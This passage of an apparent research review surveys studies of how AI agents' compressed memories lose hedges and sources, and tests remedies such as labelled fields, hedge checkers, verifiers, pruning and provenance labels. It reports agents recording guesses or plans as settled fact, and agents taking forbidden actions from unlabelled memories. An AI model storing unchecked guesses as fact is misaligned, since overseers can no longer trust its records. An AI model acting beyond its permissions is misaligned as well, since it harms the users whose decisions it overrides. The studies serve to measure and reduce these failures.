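Eight notes are weak evidence, so Kwon ran a controlled comparison with 60 claims from seven kinds of text, including project work, medicine and scheduling. For the claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the labelled version listed the patient's adult son under SOURCE and "reported, not confirmed against records" under CERTAINTY. The other version put the same words in brackets. A model compressed each version together with seven mundane notes, into at most 25 words in one condition and 12 in the other. The mundane notes and their order were the same for both versions. The same model then saw only the stored memory and the claim to look for, and judged whether the memory presented the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

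Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3 per cent of cases with the labelled field and 14.4 per cent with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 per cent. With Haiku, the field did better than brackets on 37 claims and worse on two. With Sonnet, it did better on 30 and worse on eight. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running them on Haiku. The field's advantage was 15.6 percentage points, close to the 15.9 in the first test. Kwon wrote both sets of claims, so results might differ for claims taken from real notes.

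The next table shows what happened to the claims on Haiku with the 25-word limit, in per cent.

| Outcome | Labelled field | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Stored with its doubt | 44 | 21 |
| Stored as fact | 11 | 28 |
| Left out | 45 | 52 |

Of the claims Haiku kept, it stored 20 per cent as fact when the doubt had its own field and 57 per cent when the doubt was in brackets. Across both word limits, about half of Haiku's gain from the field came from omitting fewer claims. Sonnet omitted about as many claims with the field as with brackets, so its gain came from keeping the doubt attached.

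The field helped only when the model had to cut a lot. In an early version of the experiment, the model had to compress a single short sentence, and the two formats did equally well. The resulting memory averaged 90 characters, longer than the 60-character note it came from. The effect was also small under looser limits, such as one short line per note, although Kwon measured those on only ten claims, a set that later proved unreliable. An index file with one line per entry is closer to these looser limits than to eight notes in 25 words. Labelled fields may therefore add little to ordinary memory entries, and more when an agent has to fit a long session into a short summary.

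Kwon also varied the format to find out which feature mattered. Adding labels to a doubt already on its own lines raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Padding the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence did not help either model. Stating the source and the doubt in full sentences after the claim did about as well as the labelled fields, though the data were too noisy to show that the two are equal. Hedges like "I have not checked" may therefore be safer as a plain sentence beside the claim than in brackets.

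The readers in these tests were Claude models judging Claude output. Kwon labelled 50 memories blind and agreed with them in 86 per cent of cases. The field also scored better than brackets on a word-list checker, but the checker could not confirm the separate contribution of the labels because it did not count them as expressions of doubt.

An agent could record its own guess with "own reasoning" as the source and "unverified" as the certainty. Kwon did not test this, and the certainty field was designed to describe how well a source supported a claim, not how sure the model was. A program can check that the field exists but can't easily check that its value is right, so an untested diagnosis marked "asserted" would look properly recorded. The format also lost its advantage when sources disagreed, because it has room for only one source. An agent would have the same problem if its log pointed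 to the cache and its test pointed to a dependency.

The comparison tested only one compression, and the labelled field may not survive even that. Kwon prints a memory that Sonnet made from a labelled blood-pressure record, which reads "Patient BP ~150/95 (home readings, uncalibrated)". The memory still includes the doubt, but in brackets, the form that did worst in the experiment. A second rewrite would start from this bracketed version unless the software required the same fields in every new version.

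### Comparing the note with its source

Software can also compare a note with its source text before saving it. Kwon's *FACTWASH* checker matches each stored sentence to the source sentence that shares the most content words. It then looks for hedges, attributions, negations, conditions and dates that are missing from the stored version. The basic checker uses word lists and no model.

The checker works well for negation, because English has few common ways to say "not". On text that other researchers had annotated, it found 94 per cent of negations but only 66 per cent of hedges and 49 per cent of attributions. Writers can express doubt in many more ways, and longer lists of terms helped little. Kwon added 40 terms taken from a set of unusually phrased examples, which raised detection on those examples from 25 to 92 per cent. On a second set, written afterwards, detection was 14 per cent,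 and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29 per cent. The checker missed "my sense is", for example, which is a natural way for an agent to mark its own hunch.

When asked only whether a single sentence expressed doubt, a small language model found 79 per cent of the hedges in a sample, compared with 62 per cent for the word lists. In the released tool, however, the model can only clear notes that the word lists have flagged, so it reduces false alarms but does not catch more losses. It costs about one cent per hundred notes. When Kwon let the model raise flags too, it found no new losses among real memory entries, and the three flags it added were all wrong.

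Asking a model to compare the whole note with its source did not solve the problem either. On 44 real entries, 20 of them bad, Claude Sonnet 5 caught half of the bad ones, while the word-list checker caught 95 per cent. The models often made the same mistake as the summariser, passing an entry because it had captured the "core fact" even though it had lost the hedge.

About a quarter of the checker's flags on these real entries were false alarms, as were about two thirds of its flags on entries made from business email. Kwon therefore recommends sending flagged notes for review instead of blocking them.

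This kind of check suits an agent's own guess because it needs no outside evidence. It can compare "build fails because of the cache" with the agent's working text without knowing what broke the build. But "I have not checked" shares no content words with the stored claim, and although the checker looks at some surrounding context, it could miss a doubt expressed several steps away. It also doesn't test whether a claim has become broader, so if the agent turned one failure into a rule about every build, the checker would pass it.

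Kwon examined three chains of successive versions of a memory, then built a function to follow such chains. In the chains whose hedges were on the lists, the checker flagged the rewrite that removed the last hedge. In another, paraphrasing had changed the wording so much that the checker could not match the sentences and reported them as uncheckable. Three chains are too few to show how often either happens, but the second result suggests that checking works less well on notes that have been rewritten many times. Comparing each version with the agent's original words might help, if the software still has them.

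### Asking whether the history supports the note

A broader check is whether the earlier conversation supports everything in a new memory. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested this on 391 entries that models had written from long conversations. The reference labels, based mostly on model assessments, were "supported" for 313 entries and "unsupported" or "contradicted" for 78. Three open models then decided which entries to admit. They saw either the passages the writer had cited or up to 16 passages from the earlier conversation. In a third version, they saw the same passages but had to consider each claim, relation and qualification separately. The table gives the percentage of unsupported entries that each model admitted.

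| Verifier | Cited passages | Wider history | Wider history, each part considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 76.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 89.7 | 88.5 |

The verifiers also admitted between 84 and 97 per cent of the valid entries, so they did little to separate good entries from bad. With the wider history, for example, Llama admitted 97.4 per cent of the valid entries and 89.7 per cent of the unsupported ones. Larger commercial models might do better, but Liu and Zhao did not test any.

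Searching the wider history did help with valid entries whose citations were incomplete. The cited passages alone gave too little support for 42.5 per cent of the entries in one set of conversations and 51 per cent in the other. Searching further back found enough support for about 60 per cent of these.

More thorough checking could make verifiers reject good notes. Liu and Zhao gave the verifiers supported entries and had them confirm four extra statements, all true. Gemma's admission rate for these entries fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5, while Qwen's barely changed. Rejecting a good note can lead to wrong answers. In a controlled test with questions that depended on one memory, removing that memory caused about as many wrong answers as distorting it.

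Liu and Zhao also followed memories through repeated extraction and merging, and measured the share of entries that changed whether an event was planned, was uncertain or had happened. With Gemma the share rose from 15.8 per cent at the first extraction to 78.1 per cent by the fourth round, and with Qwen from 12.0 to 92.6 per cent. In one example, a woman who "aspires" to establish a sports academy became someone who was actively building it. An agent's "might clear the cache next" could likewise become a record that it cleared the cache.

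These increases are far steeper than those in Belem and colleagues' chains of paraphrases, but the two are hard to compare because the set of entries and the writing conditions changed between Liu and Zhao's rounds. Liu and Zhao present the trend as descriptive. They judged each entry once in the verification trial, so the trial doesn't show whether a check in every round would have slowed the drift.

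When a note is based on an agent's own guess, the verifier would have to decide what the agent's words are evidence of. "Probably the cache; I have not checked" is evidence that the agent suspected the cache, but not that the cache was at fault. If the agent had written only "it's the cache", a verifier could take that as evidence that the cache was at fault. Liu and Zhao avoid a related circularity by not counting earlier memories as independent evidence. A developer could apply the same rule to the agent's own conclusions and accept only test results and other observations as evidence about the build.

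### Deleting entries that have no source

Min and Chen propose using scores from their judge, Jev, to delete unsupported entries after each compaction, leaving the rest of the summary as it is. Their main measure is the percentage of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. They used AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summary | Pruned summary |
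|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning improved reliability in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 points. The largest gain was 15 of 168 tasks, and the smallest was two of 95, a difference that could easily be chance. Average success over single runs rose in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth. Shorter summaries cut token use by 1.3 to 8.0 per cent, and the judge cost less than $2 per thousand tasks.

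Results depended on which model judged the entries. When the summarising model judged its own entries, reliability fell below that of the unpruned summaries in three of the four settings. Given the same requests five times, the GPT-5.6 Luna self-judge changed its answer on 8.6 per cent of entries and Jev on 2.1 per cent. An agent may therefore be unreliable at filtering its own notes.

Deletion can also remove useful information. In one task, the summariser had noted that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients, and the judge deleted the note. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of its three runs.

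Unlike most of the other remedies, this remedy ran at every compaction during a task. But Min and Chen measured whether the agent succeeded, not how sure the surviving entries sounded. Because the previous summary counts as a source, a guess that survives one compaction will usually survive later ones. The software deleted 30 to 40 per cent of entries at the first compaction, depending on the setting, and 9 to 18 per cent at later ones.

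Pruning could delete "check whether the cache is at fault" because it is a plan with no source in any output. The software deleted between a third and nearly three quarters of the entries listed as to-dos. If the judge then accepted "build fails because of the cache", the agent would keep the unchecked conclusion but lose its reminder to check it.

### Storing a label for the source

A label stored beside a note does not depend on the note's wording. In the full version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that best supported each new memory. Software then labelled the memory according to who wrote that message. Memories from the user were labelled authorised, those from the assistant attested, and those from tools unendorsed. An attested memory could serve as information but could not replace the user's decision.

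The agent that later read the memories took forbidden actions in 16.9 per cent of cases without the labels and in none with them. It completed 139 of the 350 permitted tasks without labels and 140 with them, so the labels did not reduce the permitted work it did. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7 per cent of the 4,453 memories. In a separate test with ready-made memories, the result depended partly on which model read them. Correct labels on flat memories cut forbidden actions from 50.3 to 5.8 per cent on average, but GPT-5.4 mini still took them in 33.1 per cent of cases.

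These labels would keep an agent's suggestion from being recorded as the user's decision, but they wouldn't show how sure the agent was. Everything the agent writes gets the same label, so a hunch about the cache and a diagnosis confirmed by three tests would both be marked "attested". A developer would need a second label for how well the agent had checked the claim, such as "guessed", "tested once" or "confirmed". Software could set this label from the log of what the agent ran, which would be more reliable than the agent's own account.

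Zhan and colleagues tested the labels over one write and one later task. Software that merges entries also needs a rule for combining their labels. Keeping the strongest label can make a guess pass for a tested result, while keeping the weakest can gradually downgrade well-supported notes. Zhan and colleagues tried something close to the second rule, giving every memory the least permissive label of any eligible source in the conversation. The rates of forbidden and permitted actions both fell to 5.1 per cent, which made the agent almost useless.

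### Storing several candidate causes

A memory can also keep the rival explanations that a flat note leaves out. BeliefMem, a system by Liao, Wang and colleagues, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a probability. With the invented figures used earlier, the entry for the failed build would give 0.6 to the cache, 0.3 to a changed dependency and 0.1 to a network fault.

A store of this kind lets new evidence change the ranking. By Bayes' rule, evidence $e$ changes the probability of each cause $h_i$ to

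$$\Pr(h_i \mid e) = \frac{\Pr(e \mid h_i)\Pr(h_i)}{\sum_j \Pr(e \mid h_j)\Pr(h_j)}.$$

Suppose the agent clears the cache and the build fails again. That would happen 5 per cent of the time if the cache was the cause, every time if a dependency had changed, and half the time if the network was at fault. The probabilities become 8 per cent for the cache, 79 per cent for the dependency and 13 per cent for the network. An agent with only the flat note would learn that the note was wrong but would have no record of what else to try.

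Storing a confidence score with each note is the remedy that best fits an agent's own guesses, because it keeps the doubt in memory. But the scores are a new source of error. Models often sound more certain than their accuracy justifies, and a stored 0.9 can mislead as much as a missing "probably". Restating a guess could also raise its score, unless the software tracks which observations it has already counted.

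### Keeping the original words

The surest way to keep a hedge is to leave the agent's words unchanged, but this usually uses more tokens. In Min and Chen's tests, agents with their full history were more reliable than agents with ordinary summaries in three of the four settings. The tasks were short enough for the full history to fit in the context window. Even on these short tasks, the pruned summaries used 12 to 46 per cent fewer tokens than the full history in three settings. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, they used 6.9 per cent more because the agent needed extra steps.

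Keeping only part of the original text takes less space, but it is hard to choose what to keep. Min and Chen also tested a tool that uses Jev to select tool calls and results and keeps them unchanged, with no summary. In every setting, agents using it were 2 to 20 points less reliable than those using ordinary summaries. Raw excerpts don't give the agent an account of where the task stands.

Another option is to store the summary with links to the original passages, so that the agent can look up how sure it was. Liu and Zhao's results suggest that links chosen by the model would often be incomplete, since the cited passages were insufficient for nearly half of the entries. For example, a link to the line where the agent blamed the cache would miss an "I have not checked" written ten steps later.

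Some software already restores details that a model leaves out of a summary. After OpenClaw's model writes a summary, the program adds any missing exact identifiers, taking up to 12 from the last ten messages. It could also copy the agent's hedged sentences, such as "The build probably fails because of the cache; I have not checked," unchanged into each new summary until a test settled the question. A word list like the one in *FACTWASH* might find about two thirds of the hedges. None of these trials included a rule for copying hedged sentences.
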